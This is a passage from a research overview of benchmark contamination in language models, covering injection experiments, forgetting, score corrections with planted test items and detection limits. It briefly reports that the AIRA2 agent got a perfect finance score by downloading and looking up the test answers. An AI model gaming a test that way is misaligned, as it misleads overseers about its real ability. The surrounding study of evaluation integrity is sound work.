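Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, try to keep that comparison fair. They give agents 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks from the MLE-bench competitions, all public before each competition's deadline, so that the agents have the same information as the human entrants. Their agent won medals in 36% of the competitions. The deadline rule covers only what the agent is given during the test, and later write-ups could still have been in the underlying model's training data. The agent also beat 92.6% of human competitors on average in eight competitions that were still running, and this result is more telling because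 no winning solution existed to copy.

*AgentGA* (2026), which describes another agent for Kaggle-style tasks, makes a more modest version of the argument. It recommends reading the scores as the performance of a system with whatever public knowledge its model has, rather than as a measure of solving each task from scratch. That is reasonable, as long as readers know which of the two the scores represent. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view. It treats public answers that an agent finds online during a test as leakage, and recommends testing agents in a closed collection of documents.

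Even Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't accept every use of public material. In practice, they allow agents to use public methods but not the answers to the test. They also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, where it beat the best recorded result on 11. After reading all the code, they flagged five of those 11 results. On a set of finance questions, the agent had got a perfect score by downloading the test answers and looking them up. On a programming task, they objected to its use of a ready-made coding model that had probably been trained on the benchmark, which is close to an overlap objection. But they accepted a result whose best run used pseudo-labelling, the method from the birdsong example.

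### Four cases

To compare the definitions, suppose that in the birdsong competition the winner's notebook counts as test text, the target documents are the notebook and her blog post, and no other document describes her solution. The performance test uses a new competition of similar difficulty, in which pseudo-labelling also helps.

| What happened | Overlap | Counterfactual | Performance on fresh tasks | Public knowledge is fair |
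|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notebook was in the training data, but the model won its medal through general skill | Contaminated | Clean | Clean | No objection |
| The model recited the notebook's code and can't solve the new competition | Contaminated | Contaminated | Contaminated | No objection, but no credit for progress |
| The model learned pseudo-labelling from the notebook and uses it well in both competitions | Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | No objection |
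| Only the blog post was in the training data; the model recovered the winner's solution from it and can't solve the new competition | Clean | Contaminated | Contaminated | No objection, but no credit for progress |

If we care about the score, overlap gives the wrong answer in the first and last cases, so it is better for flagging possible contamination than for deciding whether it occurred.

The counterfactual and performance definitions disagree only about the learned method. The counterfactual definition counts it as contamination because the model would have lost its medal without the notebook, while the performance definition does not, because the skill works on other tasks. The performance definition is more useful for estimating how much a model could speed up ordinary research, where it matters that the model can apply published methods to new problems, wherever it learned them.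 The counterfactual definition is needed to judge whether the model could have found the method by itself.

No experiment can choose between those purposes, but much of the remaining disagreement turns on questions of fact:

- How much do copies of test answers raise scores? If the effect is usually as small as it was on LAMBADA, most overlap is a false alarm.
- Can anyone estimate the removal effect for a large model without retraining it? If not, the counterfactual definition has a clear meaning but will seldom produce a verdict.
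- How many documents contain the same solution? With enough other copies, removing the notebook and the post would change nothing, and the counterfactual definition would call the recited medal clean.
- Can a test distinguish a model that recalls an answer from one that has learned a method? The dispute over the third case matters much less if evaluators can report the two separately.

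## What happens when test answers are added to training on purpose

Researchers who train their own models can add test answers to the training data on purpose, although nobody can take a document out of a finished model. They start with a corpus that lacks the target documents, train some models on it as it is and others on it with the documents added, and compare the scores. The difference is the removal effect. If adding the birdsong notebook raises the medal rate from 0.20 to 0.60, the effect is 0.40, the same as when deleting the notebook lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.20.

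Studies like this are injection experiments. Outsiders seldom know how many copies of a public web document a corpus holds or when in training the model reached them. In an injection experiment, the researchers control both. But they have to pay for the training, so most of their models are small. They also usually add thousands of test items at once, so they measure the items' combined effect. Singh lists this as a limitation of LeakScale, where items learned by the same adapter can interfere with each other.

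The early experiments used simple tests. Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested BERT, an early language model, on short classification tasks. According to *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026), Magar and Schwartz distinguished memorization (the model can reproduce a test item after pretraining) from exploitation (it answers the item correctly after fine-tuning). Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put test questions into pretraining data and found that this could inflate scores. Later studies examined how the inflation depends on the number of copies, the size of the model and the amount of other text.

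### Copies, model size and fresh text

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, with the correct answers, at random places in the text. Each inserted question appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on its group, and another 10,000 questions were left out.

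In one set of runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model whose developers worked it out. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 80.70 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 89.20 | 95.50 |
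| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 92.95 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 91.85 | 95.40 |

(The paper's text gives the third dose as 36 copies, but its table has 32.)

Four copies of the test questions added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest model's. Bordt and colleagues infer from the result for the 774-million-parameter model that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, even though one copy of 10,000 questions is only about 0.003% of that model's training text. In trial runs with single copies, they often saw differences of one or two points, which were within the margin of error.

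These figures compare planted questions with held-out questions in the same model, so they equal the removal effect only if training on the planted questions doesn't help the model answer the held-out ones. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in every benchmark they used. One benchmark has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". They filtered out the near-duplicates and then checked whether the planted questions still helped with the held-out ones. A model that had learned its planted questions almost perfectly scored 42.2% on held-out questions, compared with 41.9% for a clean model.

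Other researchers do find spillover, including Spiesberger and colleagues, who used larger models. An online version of their paper, *soft contamination*, reports gains of up to 22 points on other items from the same benchmark. When spillover occurs, comparing scores on planted and held-out questions understates the effect of planting. If a model scores 80% on planted questions and 60% on held-out ones, the gap is 20 points. But if a clean model would have scored 45% on both, planting raised the score on the planted questions by 35 points.

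The gains shrank when the models were trained on more text. For the 124-million-parameter model, planting 12 copies of a question raised scores by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text. At 15 times that amount, Bordt and colleagues found no detectable difference between scores on the planted and held-out questions. Developers now routinely train far past the Chinchilla amount. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount, and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times.

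To find out why the gains shrank, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of training and then continued training on clean text. Every group of questions still had an advantage after one more Chinchilla amount of clean text, but none did after five, including the questions the model had seen 144 times.

This required fresh text. When training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage levelled off above zero. Questions whose copies were spread evenly through training kept a larger advantage than those whose copies were clustered near the end. Copies of a popular notebook from many websites would probably be spread out in the same way, because developers usually shuffle their training data.

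Larger models also forgot. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing the original training for 13% of what remained then erased 87% of that gain. On two of the benchmarks, accuracy no longer differed significantly from the clean model's, and on the other two about 2 points of the gain remained. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as the 1-billion-parameter version, which matches the ratio of their sizes.

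Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i (which controls the size of each update) and λ is the weight decay, the share of an update from step t₁ that is left at step t₂ is

w = (1 − γλ at step t₁ + 1) × … × (1 − γλ at step t₂)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the parameters by 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps about 5% of an old update is left. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments with the 124-million-parameter model, forgetting was always faster than this formula implies. If the same is true of large models, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because they had to assume Llama's weight decay, and because an early document can also affect the model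 indirectly, by changing what it learns from later ones.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens, or seven times the Chinchilla amount. The training run also included nine other experiments. They again held out 10,000 questions. The model's score rose by about 1 point on the 8,000 questions they planted four times, and by 19 points on the 2,000 they planted 144 times. In the table above, a model of nearly the same size, trained on much less text, gained almost 16 points from four copies and 43 from 144.

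The replication casts some doubt on whether forgetting is ever complete. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted another set of questions early in training, and the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five more Chinchilla amounts of text. The effect of four copies was also significant, but the effects of the intermediate numbers of copies were not. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically. If so, the design can't reliably detect very small effects.

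### A test that requires written solutions

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than a few wrong ones, but in MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, it has to write out the solutions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test set, problems and solutions included. They trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so they could compare contaminated models directly with clean ones but couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs.

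Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set scored about as badly as clean models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up a large share of the training text, from about 2% for the largest model to about 20% for the smallest.

The models had memorized only the text of the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, no matter how much test data had been added to training. Singh found a much smaller drop after rewording programming tasks, perhaps because the models in that study were capable to begin with.

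Comparing scores on original and reworded questions can also miss contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit that used this gap in scores to check deliberately contaminated models. Compared with a clean baseline, fine-tuning on the test set widened the gap by 0.187 on average, while fine-tuning on the benchmark's official training questions barely changed it (−0.012). But training on the paraphrased test lowered the gap by 0.091, so the audit failed to flag those models.

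Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens in the correct solutions, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right token. Lower is better. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve that relates loss to C, the amount of computation used in training:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

The second term shrinks towards zero as computation grows, so E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, called the irreducible error. For clean text it was 3.594, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 3%. With 316 copies it was 0.0347, which corresponds to a probability of about 97%.

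With a single copy of the test set, almost all the models reached a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that training on one copy can reduce loss more than an infinite amount of computation on clean text. That follows only if the curve for clean text, which they fitted to five small models, holds for any amount of computation. A model trained on one copy also had a much lower loss on the solutions than a clean model did, but it still solved almost none of the problems, so the removal effect for that copy is close to zero when measured in problems solved.

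They then trained models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of text. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones. The number of test copies at which extra text began to raise the loss fell from 32 for the 34-million-parameter model to one for the 93-million-parameter model. One possible reason is that the larger model gained more from a single copy and so had more to lose.

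Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems had a similarly mixed effect. It lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss of models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models still learned some mathematics from fine-tuning, since their loss on problems with changed numbers mostly fell. But they also forgot solutions they had memorized, which raised their loss on the original test more than the learning lowered it.

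### Capacity and incentive

In these experiments, adding a few copies of a test question to the training data can raise a model's score by 16 points or not at all. *The Contamination Paradox* explains this difference by the model's capacity and incentive. Capacity is the model's number of parameters. Incentive is how much memorizing the test would reduce its training loss, compared with learning other things.

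Ten thousand of Bordt and colleagues' questions total about half a million tokens. Four copies would make up 0.08% of the text in a run of 2.5 billion tokens, but only about 0.005% in a run of 37.5 billion. Training reduces the average loss over all the text, and memorizing the questions reduces that average by a fifteenth as much in the 37.5-billion-token run. A small model has limited capacity and will mostly use it for patterns that come up more often, while a larger model can also memorize the questions.

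This accounts for the main results above, that larger models gain more from the same copies and that extra text dilutes the gain. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports the same pattern in the Hubble models, which their developers trained with planted test items. A model with 8 billion parameters responded more to small numbers of copies after training on 100 billion tokens than after training on 500 billion, and one with 1 billion parameters responded strongly only to many copies.

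But capacity and incentive don't explain everything. Bordt and colleagues found that it also matters when the model reads the test text, not only what proportion of the training text it makes up. The explanation is also hard to apply to the largest models, because they have both far more capacity and far more training text. A notebook of 10,000 tokens makes up less than a billionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so the incentive to memorize it is tiny. Finding out whether a very large model memorizes it anyway would take experiments at that scale, and the largest model in the studies so far has 8 billion parameters.

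### Test sets in the final stage of training

Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, tested much heavier contamination in much larger models. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes their French-English models, which have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They made a contaminated version of each by mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training.

With five worked examples in the prompt, the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 58.6 for the smallest model, from 67.1 to 70.1 for the middle one and from 65.9 to 81.1 for the largest. Larger models gained more, which fits the idea that capacity matters, although the benchmarks differed a little between sizes. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest model's score rose from 52.2 to 79.8.

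Godey and colleagues were surprised by how much test data this took. They varied the proportion of test data in the final training stage of the 8-billion-parameter model, which was 100 billion tokens long. The model matched the overall score of Qwen-2-7B, a competing model of similar size, only when test data made up 16% of the mix. At the higher proportions, the model went through the test sets several hundred times and still didn't get perfect scores. They think the ordinary text in the mix prevented the model from memorizing the tests completely. Above 75%, it did memorize them, but its scores collapsed if the evaluation prompt differed even slightly from the format used in training.

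Scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of the mix. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4 to 56.3, while scores on three others changed little. MMLU has medical questions in a similar format, so the model may have learned facts or a style of answering that carried over. By the counterfactual definition, the gain on CareQA depends on the planted documents just as much as the gain on MMLU does, even though those documents did not include CareQA's questions.

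When Godey and colleagues had another language model rate stories written by the contaminated models, coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point, while grammar hardly changed. A developer who secretly trained on test answers would get competitive benchmark scores without obviously ruining the model.

### How later training brings the effect back

The evidence suggests that a few copies of test answers seen early in training stop affecting scores if enough fresh text follows. But most of these measurements come from models that have only been pretrained, and developers don't release models in that state. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested what happens after pretraining.

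In one experiment, researchers took four existing models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and trained two versions of each on a further 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. One version was trained on clean data, while the other saw five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks) within the first 2 billion tokens. Outsiders can't confirm that the original models had never seen these tests, but both versions start from the same model, so comparing them still measures the effect of five additional copies.

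The contaminated version's scores rose sharply when it was trained on the test items, then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, there was no consistent difference between the two versions.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contain no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, or reinforcement learning, with sixteen attempts at each question.

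After either kind of training, the contaminated version was ahead again. The gap was more than 2 points in every case but one, and it reached 4 points for the smallest model. Supervised fine-tuning produced a wider gap than reinforcement learning for every model except the smallest.

The two methods differed more on related tests that had not leaked. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated version had no extra advantage on these tests, so the gain was specific to the leaked ones. After reinforcement learning, it was somewhat ahead on the related tests too. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the model had learned something more general from the leaked solutions. The evidence from mathematics is weaker than it looks, because the related test consists of edited GSM8K problems, and a model that remembers the originals may also have an advantage on the edited versions.

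A gap of 2 to 4 points is also fairly small for this design. The error bars reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation between training runs. The result is more convincing because the gap reopened in the same direction for nearly every model and method.

This only appears to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning made heavily contaminated models worse at the original test, because the two studies made different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one after both had gone through the same training. The amount of contamination was also very different. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, which the model had mostly forgotten, so fine-tuning had little left to erase.

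This result means that a developer could compare two models at the end of pretraining, find no difference, and wrongly conclude that the document doesn't matter. The comparison has to include the later stages of training, which takes more compute. Stopping at pretraining could be misleading in a case like Grok 4.5, because reinforcement learning on coding tasks might bring back something the model had learned from Cursor's codebase.

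### Long tasks and documents that teach

All these experiments use tests with short answers, such as a multiple-choice option, the solution to one mathematics problem or a brief Python function. An agent on MLE-bench has to write a whole program. None of the experiments added a winning notebook to the training data and then measured how many medals the agent won.

Schaeffer and colleagues' results on longer solutions give some idea of how well reciting would work. If a model reproduces each token correctly with a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of reciting 100 tokens without a mistake and less than a 2% chance of reciting 400. In practice, the chance of a mistake at each token falls as the model gets further into a memorized solution, and after enough copies in training it can recite even long solutions reliably. With fewer copies, it tends to stray from the solution partway through.

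Contaminated models score lower when they pick tokens more randomly. A setting called the temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and by a factor of about 2 for models with 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training data. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy dropped by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of around 400 tokens.

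A Kaggle notebook can run to thousands of tokens, so a model that has seen only a few copies is unlikely to recite all of it. But the winning idea in the birdsong competition fits in one sentence, and an agent that remembers it can write its own code, run it and fix the mistakes.

The experiments provide much less evidence about that kind of help. Bordt and colleagues planted only exact copies of test questions. They left out reworded ones because they thought their models were too small to use them, and pointed to earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter model gained more than 20 points from rephrased test questions. Results from small models could therefore lead us to underestimate how much a frontier model gains from a blog post.

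In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how much text it takes to teach a model a fact. They took four texts about invented people and things, had another model paraphrase each one 10,000 times, and kept adjusting how many paraphrases went into training so that the model would learn the content by the end. They used about 6.5 million tokens per text, but the model still answered only 25% of the questions about the texts correctly. This suggests that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would learn almost nothing usable from a single blog post. Larger models probably need fewer repetitions, but this experiment can't show how many fewer.

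In the other experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added a method to the training text by replacing 0.09% of it with 500,000 artificial school mathematics problems and their step-by-step solutions. The model then solved 51.5% of new five-step problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained without the added problems. The added solutions had at most ten steps, yet the model also did slightly better on twelve-step problems (6.4% compared with 2.6%). The smallest model they tried, with 179 million parameters, did poorly even on the easiest problems.

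None of the test solutions appeared in training, so the model had learned to solve problems of this kind. Even so, the removal effect on five-step problems is more than 45 points. But the model learned from half a million worked examples, whereas a research paper usually explains a new method once, perhaps with a few experiments. An agent then has to recognise a different problem where the method would help.

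To test that directly, researchers could run a competition privately, write up the winning solution in a notebook, and add the notebook to the training data of one copy of a capable model but not another. Continuing from an existing model, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did, would take much less compute than training from scratch. Both copies would then need the same later training and many attempts at the competition.

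## Correcting a contaminated score with deliberately planted test items

An injection experiment compares a model that saw the test answers with one that didn't, so it takes at least two training runs. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a way to estimate from a single run what a model would have scored without seeing the answers. Before training, the developer adds randomly chosen test items to the corpus at known rates and keeps others out. Because the developer knows which of these items the model saw and how often, they can use them to find out what memorization looks like in that model. They then apply what they learned to the rest of the benchmark, where nobody knows which items leaked.

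The planting has to happen before training, so it is too late to try this on Grok 4.5.

### The Hubble models

Testing such a correction requires a contaminated model and a matching clean model, whose score is the one the correction should recover. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs for *Hubble*. In each pair, the standard model learned from ordinary English web text. The perturbed model had the same training on the same text in almost the same order, but with extra passages inserted between documents. The models in the four main pairs have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The extra passages include book excerpts, biographies, and questions and answers from several benchmarks, such as MMLU and PopQA (short factual questions).

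A random draw decided whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In an ordinary corpus, famous questions probably have more copies and may also be easier, which makes it hard to separate the effect of copies from the effect of difficulty. The random draw removes the link between the two. The researchers also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the extra passages, so that the counts would be accurate. With all its copies, the extra text totals 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger corpus.

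The perturbed model's score minus the standard model's score estimates the removal effect of the inserted items, based on one training run for each model.

### Four estimates of the clean score

The correction uses three numbers for each test item i:

- yᵢ is 1 if the contaminated model answered the item correctly and 0 if it didn't.
- mᵢ is the estimated probability that the item was in the training data.
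- cᵢ is the estimated probability that a clean model would answer it correctly.

For a test of n items, Wei and colleagues compare four estimates:

- **Naive:** (1/n) Σ yᵢ. This is the ordinary score, with no correction.
- **Inverse propensity weighting:** Σ (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ). An item counts for less if the model has probably seen it. With perfect detection, this simply drops the contaminated items.
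- **Imputation:** (1/n) Σ cᵢ. This ignores the model's actual answers and averages the predictions for a clean model.
- **Combined:** (1/n) Σ [mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ]. This relies on the actual answer if the item looks clean and on the prediction if it looks contaminated.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 300 leaked. The leaked items are hard, and a clean model would get only 30% of them right, but the contaminated model gets 95%. Either model would get 70% of the other 700. The contaminated model's naive score is (285 + 490) / 1,000, or 77.5%, while a clean model would score (90 + 490) / 1,000, or 58%. Dropping the leaked items gives 490 / 700, or 70%, which removes only 7.5 of the 19.5 points of inflation because the remaining items are easier than the test as a whole.

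Imputation and the combined estimate both give 58% if the predictions are perfect. The last column below shows the results for imperfect predictions, assuming that mᵢ is 0.8 for leaked items and 0.1 for the rest, and that cᵢ is 0.4 for leaked items and 0.7 for the rest.

| Estimate | Perfect predictions | Imperfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 70.0% | 72.2% |
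| Imputation | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| Combined | 58.0% | 64.3% |

In causal inference, inverse propensity weighting normally gives extra weight to untreated cases that resemble the treated ones. Here that would reduce the bias by giving more weight to hard items that didn't leak, but the paper's version doesn't do this.

Developers already drop suspect items. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for coding agents, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. This gives the clean score only if the flagged problems were as hard as the others.

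### How well the correction works

To estimate mᵢ, Wei and colleagues use membership inference, which means guessing whether a text was in the training data from the probabilities that the model gives its tokens. One such measure, Min-K%++, averages over the least likely tokens, after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each position. Texts in the training data tend to contain fewer unlikely tokens. Wei and colleagues then use the planted items to fit a curve that turns this measure into a probability.

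On MMLU, with the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens, a random item that appeared once in training scored higher than a random unseen item 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 79% for items with 16 copies and almost exactly 100% for items with 64 or 256.

To estimate cᵢ, they use another language model's confidence in the right answer as a sign of how hard the item is, and fit a similar curve on clean items. They then draw 1,000 random tests of 500 items each, with 30% of the items contaminated, and compare each estimate with the standard model's score. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on MMLU in percentage points, with Qwen3 8B as the other model.

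| Estimate | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | 64 or 256 copies, hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 29.2 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 15.4 |

With one copy there is little to correct, and most of the corrections make the estimate slightly worse. With many copies of randomly chosen items, the combined estimate removes most of the error. It works much less well if the leaked items are all hard, and if they are all easy, it raises the error from 0.5 to 11.2 points. The model would have answered nearly all of the easy items correctly without the leak, but the predictions underestimate how many.

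Weighting leaves an error of 6.4 points even for items that the measure detects almost perfectly. Perfect detection means only that seen items rank above unseen ones, but an accurate estimate also requires mᵢ to be close to 1 for the seen items. A curve fitted partly on items with few copies probably doesn't reach values that high.

About ten planted items are enough to fit the memorization curve, because it has only two parameters, while the correctness predictor needs several hundred. The memorization curve also carries over to other tests fairly well. For heavily copied items, weighting with a curve fitted on planted Wikipedia passages, using the related measure Min-K%, reduced the naive score's error from 13.1 points to 5.5 on MMLU and from 24.0 to 5.8 on PopQA. For items with a single copy, it increased the error on PopQA from 2.4 points to 5.5.

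Planting test items seems worth the effort compared with choosing a cut-off by rule of thumb. Wei and colleagues adapted Singh and colleagues' earlier method, which picks the cut-off that makes the apparent gain from contamination stand out most clearly. In most settings, the adapted method flagged about 60% of items when only 30% had leaked.

The simulation leaves out any inflation that could come from leaked items improving a model's answers to clean ones, because it takes the clean answers from the standard model. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that such spillover is part of generalization and needs no correction, which is disputable. The choice makes little difference for these models. In the Hubble paper, Wei and colleagues found that the perturbed models did no better than the standard ones on held-out items, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag.

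People who only want to rank models may not need a correction. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compares rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased test items. The rankings correlate at 0.997, and no model moves by more than three places. The comparison can't rule out gains from contamination that survive paraphrasing, but a ranking based on newly written items also correlates with the original at 0.972. But a company deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability needs the score itself, and inflation shared by all models would still mislead it.

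### When contamination is too faint to detect

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three statistical methods for detecting whether a model trained on a given dataset. Across 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 checks. One method, which compares the suspect items with items the model has certainly not seen, was right in 28 of 32 checks when the two sets came from the same source, but gave false alarms when they differed in other ways. Another method needed more text than a benchmark contains. The paper concludes that records of what went into training are still the most reliable evidence. Planting test items is a partial remedy, because randomly choosing which items to plant makes the seen and unseen sets comparable.

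Even with matched items, a small leak can be undetectable. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how small. Suppose an auditor checks m items, of which a share α was in the training data. Let e be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items on some measure of memorization, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real leak, the smallest detectable share is roughly

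α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

The square root means that halving the detectable share takes four times as many items.

To see how e depends on the form of the leak, Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter model on text that included 200 reading-comprehension questions, four copies each. They compared the results with clean runs. The gap was about 1.0 for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.4 for questions with their words shuffled. If the training text contained only the answers, there was no measurable gap. Putting the first two values into the formula gives these detectable shares:

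| Items checked | Exact copies (e = 1.0) | Paraphrases (e = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11% | 16% |
| 75 | 29% | 41% |
| 20 | 56% | 79% |

The smaller tests probably do worse than this. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose how many items to check, the chance of detection fell short of 80% in all nine valid trials, ranging from 1% to 74%. The formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for small samples. Simulating the actual test gave safer sample sizes, and in one case showed that no sample size they could justify would be enough.

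They also separate two quantities that people easily confuse. The training injection fraction is the share of the benchmark that went into training. The audit exposed fraction is the share of the audited items that were in the training data. If 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items were in the training data, the injection fraction is 20%. If an auditor checks those 200 and 200 unseen items, the exposed fraction is 50%. The auditor can change the exposed fraction by choosing different items, but changing the injection fraction requires training a new model.

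The 30% contamination in Wei and colleagues' simulation is the fraction of test items that were exposed. They tested the same trained model on different mixtures of items, so their results show how the correction performs as the mixture changes, but not how a model would behave if its developer had leaked more of the benchmark.

### Whether planted items resemble leaked ones

The correction assumes that memorizing a planted item looks the same as memorizing one that leaked by accident. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers fine-tuned models on records containing invented four-digit codes, then hid each code and checked where the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities.

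The ranking also depended on when the copies appeared in training and how many copies other codes had. In a small model, moving a code's eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last fifth improved the median rank from about 1,000th to about 90th. In a 20-billion-parameter model, codes with four copies had a median rank of about 970th when every planted code had four copies, but first when the training data also contained codes with more copies.

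The form of the record had the largest effect. When the prompt showed the code during training, the model learned to copy it and memorized almost nothing, even after 64 repetitions. When the prompt didn't show the code, 16 repetitions were enough for the model to rank it first.

These experiments cover only fine-tuning. In pretraining, the Hubble researchers found little interference between types of planted text when they trained separate models on test sets, biographies and book passages. Still, a developer who plants items evenly through training could misjudge a late leak or one in a different format. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds under several plausible timings and formats.

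### What research tasks would need

MLE-bench has 75 competitions and PaperBench has 20 papers. Planting ten tasks would use up a large part of either benchmark for that model, and neither has the several hundred tasks that the correctness predictor needs. PaperBench's 8,316 grading requirements don't solve this, because all the requirements for one paper leak together. Shihab and colleagues count related items like these as one unit.

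The developer would also have to plant a different kind of text. In Hubble, the leaked text is the test question with its answer, and a membership measure can check exactly that string. For the birdsong competition, the relevant text is the winner's notebook or blog post. The measure could be applied to the notebook, but a model may have memorized the notebook without being able to use it, or may use its method without having memorized the wording. Comparing the agent's code with the original may not help either. *SWE Atlas* reports that passing test suites written by agents typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference solution.

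Clean tasks are also hard to find. The correctness predictor learns from items the model has not seen, but nearly every old Kaggle competition has public solutions. The second model, which supplies the difficulty estimates, was probably trained on them too.

Private competitions would avoid most of these problems too. If a developer planted the winning write-ups for a random half of them, comparing medal rates between the halves would measure the removal effect within a single model, with no need to detect memorization. The comparison would need many competitions, though. If medal rates vary between competitions with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.18. An effect of 0.40, as in the birdsong example, would probably be visible, but one of 0.10 would not.

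## Estimating the effect of removal with influence functions

Developers have to plant test items before training starts, but they can apply influence functions to a finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training document. The method uses calculus to work out how the model would change if the document counted for slightly less in training, then extrapolates to the case where it counts for nothing.

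Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel used them in 1974 to study how much one odd data point can shift a result. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

Training looks for parameters, θ, that make the loss small. If ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on document i, the average loss over N documents is

J(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)]

Suppose for now that training finds the lowest point of J exactly.

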